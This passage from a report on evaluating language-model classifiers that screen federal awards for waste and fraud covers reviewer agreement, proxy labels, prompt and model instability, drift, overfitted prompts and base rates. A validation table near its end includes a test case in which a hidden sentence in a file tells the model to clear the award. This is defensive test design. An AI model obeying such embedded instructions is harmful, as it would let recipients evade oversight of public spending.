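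The choice of experts depends on the category. A historian can tell what a flap-book project is for, but judging whether an agency overpaid for software licenses takes someone who buys them.

When the two reviewers disagree, a third person adjudicates and records the cause. One reviewer may have made an ordinary mistake, such as missing a page. The rubric may have a gap, in which case the agency fixes it and tests the new version on fresh awards, since the reviewers have already argued about the old ones. Sometimes both reviewers have read everything and applied the rules properly, and the award still fits two answers. The adjudicator should then mark it "indeterminate" and not try to resolve it further.

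An award can also be indeterminate because evidence is missing, but that evidence can often be obtained. McDonald said that, for the instructors' workshops, one would have to "drill down into the application" to learn how it defined under-served students and whether it gave anyone a preference. The reviewer should therefore label that grant "indeterminate from the description" and request the application.

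### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Before using the labels to judge a model, the agency needs to know whether its reviewers can apply the rubric consistently. It could check this by having them label, for example, 200 awards.

| | Reviewer B: yes | Reviewer B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: yes** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Reviewer A: no** | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

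They agree on 160 of the 200, or 80 percent, but most of that agreement comes from both of them usually saying "no." If two people labeled awards at random, each saying "yes" to 20 percent, both would say "yes" to 4 percent of awards (0.2 × 0.2) and both would say "no" to 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68 percent by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how far the reviewers got beyond chance:

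kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, a little over a third of the way from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1). Of the 60 awards that at least one reviewer marked "yes," the reviewers agreed on only 20. A model's measured precision would therefore depend heavily on which reviewer's labels were used.

Kappa depends on how common the category is. If the same reviewers had agreed on 80 awards as "yes" and 80 as "no", with the same 40 splits, raw agreement would still be 80 percent but kappa would be 0.6. Comparing kappas for a rare problem and a common one can mislead, so an agency should publish the whole table along with kappa.

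It also helps to check which reviewer said "yes" when the two disagreed. In the table, each reviewer said "yes" in half of the 40 splits, which suggests that they are reading the rubric differently from case to case or being careless. If reviewer A had said "yes" in all 40, A would probably be setting a lower bar, and the agency could probably fix that with a clearer rule.

Kappa measures how consistently reviewers apply a rule, so it can be high even when the labels are wrong. For example, two reviewers who both count every mention of "access" as DEI will agree almost perfectly. Someone still has to check that the rule matches the policy or law it came from.

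### Stand-ins for the truth

Since reviewers cannot adjudicate fraud, evaluators use substitutes for the final answer, often called proxies.

| Proxy | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | A court found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt | Fraud that nobody noticed, that prosecutors declined to pursue, or that ended in a settlement; recent cases still in progress |
| Settlement | The recipient agreed to terms that ended a claim | Whether the claim was true, if the recipient admitted nothing; sometimes, which of several awards was at fault |
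| Audit finding | Auditors compared the spending with a requirement and documented a gap | Awards that nobody audited; usually, whether the recipient meant to deceive |
| Reviewer opinion | An expert applied the rubric to the file | Anything outside the file, such as a forged invoice or a person's state of mind |

Of the labels in the table, convictions are the most reliable for confirming fraud but the least reliable for ruling it out, because an award without a conviction may never have been investigated. Labels drawn only from investigated cases also miss any fraud that nobody looked into. An agency can get reviewers' opinions on any award within weeks, including unflagged ones, but those opinions can't establish fraud. They are a reasonable reference for a narrower claim, such as "this invoice has no proof of delivery". An agency that wants to validate fraud flags this year may do best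 to validate that narrower claim and describe the flags in those terms.

Audit findings work better as labels for improper payments than for fraud, because audit findings and improper payments both involve a departure from a requirement. Courts and auditors rarely label spending as conflicting with policy, so reviewers must judge that category against a written policy.

What the agency did with an award is a bad proxy for whether the flag was correct. If someone had scored the humanities screen by the share of flagged grants that DOGE later canceled, random flags would have had about 97 percent precision, because about 97 percent of all grants were canceled. DOGE also used the flags to choose which grants to cancel, so the score would have measured how closely it followed them.

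### How wrong labels distort precision

When few flags are correct, even a small rate of reviewer error can greatly inflate the measured precision. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 awards and 30 of them have the problem, so its precision is 3 percent. Reviewers recognize 90 percent of the real cases and correctly clear 90 percent of the rest, which means they confirm 27 of the 30 real cases but also 97 of the 970 sound awards. The agency counts 124 confirmed flags and reports a precision of 12.4 percent, about four times the true figure.

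In general:

measured precision = (true precision × reviewers' recall) + ((1 − true precision) × (1 − reviewers' specificity))

An agency that knows its reviewers' error rates can work backward:

true precision = (measured precision + reviewers' specificity − 1) / (reviewers' recall + reviewers' specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, that is 0.024 / 0.80, or 3 percent again. But a small mistake in the assumed error rates can change the result a lot. If the agency believed its reviewers' specificity was 88 percent when it was really 90, the same formula would give about 0.5 percent. To measure the error rates, the agency needs a set of awards whose status it has established by a stronger method, such as a full audit, and has mixed into the reviewers' pile without telling them.

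Showing reviewers the model's explanation can make the bias much worse. If persuasive explanations cut reviewers' specificity on flagged awards from 90 to 70 percent, reviewers would wrongly confirm the flags on 291 sound awards, and measured precision would rise to about 32 percent even though the flags were no more accurate.

Proxies that miss cases have the opposite effect and make measured precision too low. If 300 of the 1,000 flagged awards were fraudulent but prosecutors had won convictions on only 30, an evaluator who used convictions as labels would report a precision of 3 percent instead of 30 percent. Neither a low score against convictions nor a high score from reviewers who saw the classifier's explanations is therefore enough on its own to show how well the classifier works.

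### When more than one answer is defensible

This arithmetic assumes that each award has one right answer. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that assumption fails in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They examined language models that rate the output of other AI systems, which are checked by the same method described above, in which people rate some items and the evaluator compares the model's ratings with theirs. For many items, more than one rating may be correct. A rater who must choose one cannot record that another was also acceptable. People and models may also choose differently between acceptable ratings, and the evaluator will then count the difference as the model's error.

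Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge model that looks best under one way of collecting ratings can be among the worst under another. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 awards have a clear answer and the other 40 could defensibly be answered either way. Reviewers who must choose say "no" to 30 of the ambiguous awards and "yes" to 10. Model A gets all 60 clear awards right and says "yes" to all 40 ambiguous ones. Model B gets 6 of the clear awards wrong and says "no" to all the ambiguous ones. Scored against the reviewers' forced choices, Model B wins with 84 correct to Model A's 70, but if either answer is accepted on the ambiguous awards, Model A wins with 100 to 94.

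| Scoring method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers must choose one answer | 70 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Reviewers may mark both answers as defensible | 100 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

The first method scores Model B higher because Model B, like the reviewers, tends to answer "no" when a case is doubtful. Yet Model B made all the real mistakes in the example.

That doesn't make Model A the better tool for screening awards, because it flags 40 awards that a reasonable person could have left alone. The recipients would have good grounds to complain if the agency acted on those flags. Counting either answer as correct is suitable for comparing how well models apply a rubric, but when funding is at stake, the ambiguous flags should be reported separately. If 100 flags include 45 that only a "yes" fits, 30 that only a "no" fits and 25 that could go either way, the agency should report precision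 as 45 to 70 percent. An office can use the upper figure if it is only deciding which files to read first, but should use the lower one if it means to cancel awards.

Validation data should keep reviewers' disagreement, even though an "indeterminate" label postpones a choice that officials eventually have to make about funding the award. An official can still decide the case, on the record and with reasons. Forcing reviewers to choose earlier, in the validation data, turns an unsettled policy question into a "yes" or "no" that later readers will take for a fact about the award. Reviewers can use "indeterminate" to avoid reading a long file, so anyone who marks both answers should have to write down the reading of the rubric that supports each.

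## How prompts, models and manipulated documents change the flags

Reference labels let an agency score a classifier, but the score holds only for the prompt, model and run that produced the flags. The same model can flag an award on Monday and clear it on Tuesday although nobody has touched the file. The flip rate measures how often this happens. It is the share of awards whose classification changes when the prompt, model or run changes and the document does not. For two settings tried on the same awards:

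flip rate = awards that receive different labels / all awards tested

### Wording, examples and answer format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar and colleagues, 2023) studied changes that leave a prompt's meaning alone, such as spacing, capital letters and separators. Accuracy could range from 3.6 to 80.4 percent depending on the format, according to the summary in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026). The models tested are long out of date, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest.

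Liu's own experiment varied only the wording of the prompt. It used twenty prompts, ten formal and ten conversational, to have a model sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a number, a place or a person. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, got 80.8 percent right with the best prompt and 54.6 percent with the worst, though most people would take the two for the same instruction. The best prompt told the model to examine the meaning of the question, and the worst asked what kind of answer someone asking it would expect.

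A newer model did better on a yes-or-no task, but the prompt's wording still affected its labels. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label job tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Another model then reworded the prompt three times, keeping its categories, numerical thresholds and rules. On 1,000 tasks, the reworded prompts gave the original label 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 percent of the time, so each rewording changed between 11 and 16 percent of the labels. The sample had equal numbers of tasks from every exposure level, so it may have included more borderline cases than an ordinary portfolio of awards would.

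*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 questions with reworded versions and found no statistically reliable change in how often four models made the choice under study. But this result concerns overall rates, which can stay the same even when individual answers change in opposite directions.

A classifier's results depend more on the exact wording of a prompt when the prompt is vague. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. When Llama 3.1, an older open model, judged whether film reviews were positive, its accuracy averaged 69 percent with the bare prompts and 85 percent with the fuller ones, and it varied less among the fuller ones. On news topics, however, the fuller prompts often did worse. Clearer definitions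 can also help. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models.

A leading question lowers the threshold for flagging a contract. "Does this contract show any sign of waste?" makes a yes more likely, much as the words "at all" did in the humanities-grant prompt. An evaluator can measure this effect by also asking the same model the opposite question, "Is this contract a reasonable use of public money?" If the model answers yes to both questions for 40 of 300 contracts, its judgment of those 40 depends on the phrasing. A neutral prompt names both categories and lists the evidence needed for each.

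Many prompts include a few solved examples. Pecher and colleagues found that two per category removed much of the sensitivity. However, models can also be sensitive to the order of the examples, and Sclar and colleagues cite work on overcoming this. The order of the answer options can matter too, according to research reviewed in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025). Both effects are easy to test by shuffling the examples or options and running the awards through the classifier again.

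Some of the sensitivity to prompts that researchers have measured comes from how they score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks. Common scoring methods match exact wording or compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, so they can mark a correct answer wrong when its form is unexpected. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are less sensitive to prompt changes than researchers had believed.

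This is a good objection to the older benchmark figures, but it should reassure an agency less. When people checked a sample of the answers, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for only 73 percent of the questions. An agency's own program also has to read the model's answers, and it can make the mistakes Hua and colleagues describe. A program that searches for the word "wasteful" will flag the recipient of an award that the model called "not wasteful". Evaluators should compare the model's raw answers with the labels the program recorded and fix any misreadings before measuring the flip rate.

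### Repeated runs and different models

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Many people assume this makes the answers repeatable.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested the assumption on a task close to contract screening. The models had to decide whether public documents about blood glucose meters satisfied a stated requirement, and could answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki used seven commercial models through two routes each, for example directly from the developer and through a cloud company. Each of these 14 deployments received the same 70 requests five times a day on two consecutive days. Twelve of the 14 changed at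 least one label. Some results from the first day:

| Model and route | Requests whose label changed, of 70 | Requests whose cited passages changed, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 |

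One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" answers cited different studies in the same document. A reviewer who saw only one of the five answers would have had no sign that the case was doubtful.

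Setting the temperature to zero did not solve the problem. Eight of the deployments rejected the setting, Google's four ignore it, and four of Claude Haiku 4.5's labels still changed through one of its routes. Part of the cause is that servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences depend on what else is in the batch. Suzuki demonstrated this on a private server with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When eight senders used the server at once, 5 of the 70 labels changed. Software that removes the effect of batching made every output identical but lengthened the run by 18 percent.

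Consistency also depends on the task. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), GPT-4o mini checked online product listings for errors and gave the same answer in 99 percent of cases over five runs. Checking a listing probably requires less interpretation than deciding whether a long document meets a requirement.

Switching to another model can change far more labels than running the same one again. When GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled the same 1,863 sentences for *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026), they agreed on 75.9 percent of the labels for tone and 72.5 percent of those for the speaker's certainty. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models and three human coders the same texts from 14 political-science studies, and found that the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the human coders. It therefore makes sense to send awards that two good models classify differently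 to a reviewer, who may find a gap in the rubric.

### Models that change under the same name

An agency that uses a model through a provider does not decide when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) calls the change version drift if the provider keeps the same model under the same name but alters how it runs, for instance by changing a safety filter or a default setting. If the provider replaces the model or shuts it down, the paper calls it product drift.

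Facchini had language models act as venture investors and decide how much to invest in each startup. The test kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's gender, origin and university, and Facchini ran it three times over 13 months. Within a year, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the access route the test used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. No provider promised more than six months' notice of changes, and in both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

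An error rate measured in spring may describe a model that the agency no longer uses in the fall. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the system named in compliance documents may not be the one that users reach.

An evaluator who tests a model on only one day can miss small changes in its labels. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels, depending on the route, differed between the days.

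Random variation can also look like a change in the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day, while the next day's version failed one. The provider may have silently changed something, as the paper suggests, but a single failure could equally be chance. Only repeated runs on both days could tell the two apart. The paper's evidence on output format is more useful to an agency. Some newer Claude versions returned empty data or wrapped their output in extra material, either of which could break a program that expects the old format.

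### A stability test

To measure these effects on its own files, an agency can draw 300 awards at random from its portfolio and obtain reference labels for them. Someone then writes ten paraphrases of the working prompt that keep its definition, exclusions and answer categories. Changing "clearly wasteful" to "possibly wasteful" would not qualify, because it lowers the threshold. Two other people compare each paraphrase with the original, and the agency replaces any that either of them rejects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used two language models for this check, and they rejected 23 of 285 rewrites.

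The agency runs the original prompt and the ten paraphrases three times each on two models, which takes 19,800 requests (300 × 11 × 3 × 2). To separate wording from chance, it takes the majority label of the three runs before comparing prompts or models. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What changes | Settings compared | Average flip rate between two settings | Awards that changed at least once |
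|---|---|---|---|
| The run | 3 | 4% | 18 of 300 |
| The wording | 11 | 9% | 72 of 300 |
| The model | 2 | 14% | 42 of 300 |

The values in the last column tend to rise with the number of settings, so they mean little unless the agency publishes the number of settings beside them. The average flip rate is easier to compare between tests.

When flags are rare, the flip rate can be low even if a large share of the flags change. Suppose the classifier flags 30 of 300 awards in each of two runs, but six of the flags move to different awards in the second run. Twelve awards have changed category, so the flip rate is 4 percent, but 20 percent of the awards flagged in the first run are no longer flagged. An agency should report this second percentage too, because the flagged awards are the ones it may act on.

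If none of the 300 awards flips between two runs, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence), or about 900 contracts in a portfolio of 90,000.

The reference labels are needed because stable answers can still be wrong. In the example, 228 awards kept the same label under every wording. Suppose a comparison with the reviewers' labels reveals that 24 of those 228 are wrong. No stability test could find these errors, because the labels never change. Liu found that taking a majority vote across ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9 percent and made the labels much more repeatable, at ten times the cost. But voting only helps when the prompts disagree, so it would not correct these 24 labels either.

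*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on content moderation, where they decide whether to flag text as harmful. One small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, and another, OLMo 2 7B, missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. These error rates barely changed when Hu repeated the tests with different random seeds. Both models are older and weaker than an agency should choose today, but the results show that a model's consistency across repeated tests is not evidence of its accuracy.

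### Tuned prompts and locked test sets

Someone who can choose the prompt and model after seeing the results can often get the conclusion they want. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this with 37 labeling tasks from published social science, 18 models and 13 million labels. They used the labels to check 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. In 94.4 percent of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. In 68.3 percent of the cases where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction.

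Honest researchers would also often have reached wrong conclusions, for about 31 percent of the hypotheses with the better models and about half with the smallest. The test was severe because a few changed labels can make a result gain or lose statistical significance, and for results near the significance threshold the error rate approached 70 percent. Newer models would probably do better, but careful prompt writing would not have offered much protection. Prompt design accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21 percent for the nature of the task.

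An official who wants to show that one office wastes more than another can likewise choose the model and prompt that best support that claim. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. Statistical corrections based on human labels can also reduce false differences, but they hide more of the real ones.

Even a team with no preferred answer will overrate its prompt if it uses the same awards to improve the prompt and to score it. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts on 100 labeled awards, and all 20 are really 80 percent accurate. If the prompts made their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 would score about 87 percent on average by luck, and the team would report a seven-point gain that does not exist. Real prompts tend to fail on the same awards, which shrinks this effect. Editing the prompt to fix particular awards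 enlarges it, because an instruction written for one mistaken flag may do nothing for others. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?*, a prompt change that seemed to work on a small validation sample failed on the full dataset. The list of past errors in the Veterans Affairs prompt carries the same risk.

The remedy is to divide the labeled awards before anyone writes a prompt. The team uses one part for development and may look at it as often as it likes. Someone outside the team keeps the rest as a locked test set and runs the finished classifier on it once. If the team changes the prompt because of a disappointing score, those awards become development data, and the next official score needs new ones. Keeping all of a vendor's contracts in the same part helps, since near-copies in both parts would let the team unknowingly tune on the test answers.

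The score therefore applies only to one fixed version of the classifier. The record of that version should contain the full prompt with its examples, the exact model identifier, the settings, the date and the program that parses the answers. It should also name the route used to reach the model, because in Suzuki's results Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its cited passages on 11 requests through one route and on 1 through the other. The record also needs to include the software that turns scanned pages into text. When Suzuki ran that software without protection against batching, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents before it reached the model that judges them.

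An agency that rents a model can keep its own prompt fixed, but only the provider can keep the model from changing. The agency can control updates by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but it then has to maintain those servers and may have to give up a more accurate commercial model.

An agency that rents its model needs to retest it after every announced update and run a smaller check on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing on both a fixed regression set, so that versions can be compared, and a fresh set of cases that reflects how the incoming material has changed. It measures drift between versions by the flip rate on the fixed set. Some flips may be corrections of old errors rather than new faults.

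Suppose rerunning the same version changes the flags on 12 of 300 awards. If the new version also changes about 12, there is little sign that the update mattered. If it changes 45, reviewers should read those 45 awards before the agency uses the new flags. If the team tunes the prompt on this fixed set after each update, the set is no longer useful for scoring, so the locked set has to stay separate.

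### Documents written to pass the screen

Recipients can also change their documents to suit the classifier. In late March 2025, Sahil Lavingia published the Veterans Affairs script on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. He told ProPublica that a couple of the department's contractors then wrote to him with questions, wanting to make sure their contracts survived or to learn why their contracts had been cut. Lavingia thought this kind of transparency was good, and there is no indication that the contractors did anything improper.

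However, firms can learn from the script what to write. It spares direct patient care, so a firm that has studied it knows to mention patients early in its next proposal. A company that maintains ceiling lifts could do so honestly, which would correct a weakness in the screen. But a consultant whose work has nothing to do with hospitals could do it too, perhaps without writing anything false. Keeping the prompt secret would make this harder, but it would also stop honest recipients from learning which rule they had supposedly broken. Publishing the rubric and keeping the test awards private is a reasonable compromise.

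Falsified records are a more serious problem. In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between contractors and federal agencies, dismissed a claim by Venergy, a construction management company, as a sanction for altered financial statements. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026), Venergy wanted about $4.23 million from the VA for contract delays. The VA alleged that somebody had used electronic white boxes to hide schedules of contracts and earnings in three years of statements. The board found that the manipulation would have left the VA defending itself against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million.

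AI's role in the case is uncertain. The chief executive and the company's outside accountant both denied altering the records. The chief executive said that a former employee who favored the AI tool Grok had access to the relevant software account, but the executive did not know whether that person had changed anything. Covering part of a page with a white box does not require AI, but AI may improve the quality of forgeries. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, expects AI-made fakes to become harder for people to detect.

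The alteration was discovered because a VA damages expert could not reconcile the statements with information the department already had. A classifier that read only the altered pages would have lacked that information. A more capable classifier would have had the same problem, because a competent forgery has no internal inconsistencies to detect.

To test for manipulation, the validation set needs several versions of the same file:

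| Version | What differs from the original | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewrite | Wording only | Same label |
| Favorable rewrite | Emphasis and vocabulary borrowed from the prompt, with the same facts | Same label |
| Embedded instruction | A sentence, visible or hidden, that tells the model to clear the award | Same label, and a report of the sentence |
| Falsified record | An amount, date or missing page that conflicts with another record | A report of the conflict |
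| Innocent oddity | A lawful redaction, a bad scan or a corrected invoice | No flag for the oddity |

The people who write the favorable versions should have read the prompt, as a determined contractor would, but should not have helped to tune it. Their rewrites should be compared with neutral ones, because any rewriting flips some labels. Suppose the classifier correctly flags 60 original files. After neutral rewriting, 4 of them lose their flags, and after favorable rewriting, 21 do. The difference of 17 files, or 28 percent of the correct flags, is a fair estimate of how many flags recipients can avoid by wording their documents favorably.

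The innocent oddities are included to measure how often a classifier wrongly flags legitimate documents. A classifier that flags every redacted page would catch documents like Venergy's, but it would also flag those of every company that lawfully redacts a bank account number.

Evaluators should run the classifier on the falsified files twice, first on their own and then with the records that contradict them, such as earlier financial statements or the agency's own payment data. If the classifier catches the conflict only with those records, the agency has to supply them whenever it screens an award. If it misses the conflict both times, the agency needs a separate program or an accountant to compare the figures. People who invent forgeries for a test tend to use methods they already have in mind, so the test set should also include altered documents from closed cases, and the agency should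 add new ones as investigators find them.

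## How rare fraud limits the value of a flag

A classifier can pass all of these tests and still flag mostly sound awards. This happens when bad awards are so rare that even a small error rate among the sound ones produces more false flags than there are bad awards to find.

In an invented example, an agency screens 100,000 awards, 1 percent of which have the problem it is looking for. Its classifier has a recall of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 bad awards and 4,950 (5 percent) of the 99,000 sound ones.

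| | Bad | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 flags, 900 are right and 4,950 fall on sound awards, so precision is 15.4 percent. The screen is still informative, since a flagged award is about 15 times as likely to be bad as one drawn at random, and an unflagged award has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being bad.

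Better recall would barely help. If the classifier caught all 1,000 bad awards and made the same false flags, precision would rise only to 16.8 percent. Better specificity makes a large difference:

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 99 | 90.1% |

For 90 percent precision, the classifier can make no more than 100 false flags among 99,000 sound awards, which requires a specificity of about 99.9 percent. That is hard to achieve and to demonstrate. A classifier that made no false flags on 300 sound test awards could still have a true specificity of only 99 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that specificity is at least 99.9 percent takes about 3,000 sound awards with no false flags.

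### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works for any portfolio. Statisticians know it as Bayes' rule:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all awards that are bad and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are sound and flagged. In the example, the fraction is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4 percent.

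With recall and specificity fixed at 90 and 95 percent, precision depends entirely on prevalence:

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 100,000 awards | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 81.8% |

Precision measured on a test set therefore applies only to portfolios with the same prevalence. Developers often test on equal numbers of sound and bad awards, because a random sample would contain few bad ones. Given 100 of each, this classifier would flag 90 of the bad awards and 5 of the sound ones, and its developers could truthfully report 95 percent precision. In the portfolio of 100,000 awards, the same classifier has a precision of 15.4 percent.

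The number of flags is also a poor guide to prevalence. If every award in the portfolio were sound, the screen would still raise 5,000 flags. Even if no research proposal carried a real risk, a screen with 94 percent specificity would flag about as many proposals as the foreign-risk reviews did.

### What a second check adds

It is easier to combine several pieces of evidence by working with odds. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the odds that an award is bad are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the number of times more likely a bad award is to receive one than a sound award:

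likelihood ratio = recall / (1 − specificity)

Here it is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, or 2:11, which again gives a probability of 2 in 13, or 15.4 percent. Reaching 90 percent, or odds of 9:1, would take a likelihood ratio of 891. Few single pieces of evidence are that strong, but several weaker ones can combine to reach that ratio if they are independent.

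Suppose the agency compares the invoices for all 5,850 flagged awards with delivery records. This second check catches 80 percent of bad awards and wrongly marks 2 percent of sound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 40. It marks 720 of the 900 correctly flagged awards and 99 of the 4,950 falsely flagged ones. Of the 819 awards that remain, 88 percent are bad. However, the agency also drops 180 bad awards that the classifier had caught, which lowers the share of all bad awards it finds from 90 percent to 72 percent.

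The multiplication works only if the checks make their mistakes independently. A sound award that the classifier wrongly flagged must be no more likely than other sound awards to fail the second check, and a bad award that the classifier caught must be no easier for the second check to catch than one it missed.

A second prompt to the same model does not meet this condition, because the model reads the same text, with the same gaps, and applies the same learned associations. If it flagged a ceiling-lift contract because the file opened with boilerplate and the pages that mattered were missing, rewording the question will not supply those pages. Asking the model to double-check its own flag has the same weakness.

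The effect can be large. Suppose the second prompt has the same recall and specificity as the first across the whole portfolio, but repeats 80 percent of the first prompt's false flags and 95 percent of its correct ones. The table, which again uses invented numbers, compares this prompt with an equally accurate check whose errors are independent of the first prompt's.

| Second check on the 5,850 flags | Bad awards flagged again | Sound awards flagged again | Precision |
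|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | about 248 | 77% |
| Second prompt to the same model | 855 | 3,960 | 18% |

Once the first prompt has flagged an award, a flag from the second has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 (0.95 / 0.80), not 18. An official who sees that "two separate AI reviews" flagged the award may be far more confident than this ratio justifies.

A model from another company probably shares fewer errors with the first, but it still reads the same file, and some documents are hard for any model. Using different records can help more if they don't come from the same faulty source. Two checks that take a contract's value from an outdated version of the contract will make the same mistake. An agency can measure the overlap by running the second check on labeled awards that the first one flagged, then dividing the share of correct flags it repeats by the share of false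 flags it repeats.

### How common is fraud?

Bayes' rule requires a prevalence, but fraud can't be counted directly because some of it goes undetected. Agencies reported between $4.41 billion and $7.31 billion a year in court-confirmed fraud for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, according to GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024). These totals leave out settlements, and the reporting is unreliable. For example, the Defense Department reported no confirmed fraud for 2021, although its inspector general had reported at least $1.1 billion.

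GAO's estimate of $233 billion to $521 billion a year is meant to include the rest. GAO used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities to find the range of possible results. The data came mainly from the inspectors general of 12 agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal obligations (legal commitments to spend). GAO divided fraud into three categories: adjudicated, detected but not adjudicated, and undetected.

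For each agency and category, the simulation drew a number of cases from a range based on five years of data, drew a loss for each case, and scaled the total to the agency's obligations. GAO assumed that less certain cases generally involved smaller losses. To allow for false alarms, it assumed no loss in up to half of the potential cases that had not led to a full investigation. There are no data on undetected fraud, so GAO tried 12 models of how it might relate to detected fraud. In one, there were as many undetected cases as detected ones. GAO ran the simulation 1,000 times and reported the middle 90 percent of the results.

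The low end of the range is more than 30 times the highest annual total for confirmed fraud, so most of the estimate must come from fraud that no court has confirmed. GAO found its result in line with 46 other studies. But it had also adjusted the simulation where interim results differed materially from what it knew about an agency, and some of that knowledge came from the same studies, so the agreement is weaker support than an independent check would be.

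The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rejected the estimate. In a letter that GAO printed with its report, OMB called the range "simply not plausible" and calculated that the losses would equal 4 to 8 percent of the money the government paid out. OMB argued that, once low-risk spending such as interest on the public debt was excluded, ordinary programs would have fraud rates like those of pandemic unemployment insurance, which GAO had put at 11 to 15 percent of spending.

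GAO replied that the upper end of its range reflects high-risk periods such as the pandemic, and that OMB had no data to show that the excluded spending was safe. GAO's reply on interest payments, that fraud adds to the debt and so to the interest, was weak because this does not make the payments themselves fraudulent. Still, OMB's argument works mainly against the upper end of the range. Raising the rate from 8 percent to 11 percent requires treating about 27 percent of outlays as free of fraud, while reaching 11 percent from 4 percent requires excluding about 64 percent, which is much harder to defend.

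OMB has since changed its position. In *OMB says fraud losses 'in the hundreds of billions' annually*, Rowland quotes an OMB spokesman under the Trump administration who said the losses were "certainly numbering in the hundreds of billions". GAO has no plans to update the estimate, and as of March 2026 OMB had no progress to report on two recommendations for better fraud data. The change therefore seems to reflect a new administration rather than new evidence.

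The estimate equals 3 to 7 percent of average federal obligations, but GAO warned against applying those percentages to any agency or program, and OMB agreed. An agency makes this mistake if it uses 5 percent as the base rate in Bayes' rule because that is the middle of the range.

### Improper-payment rates

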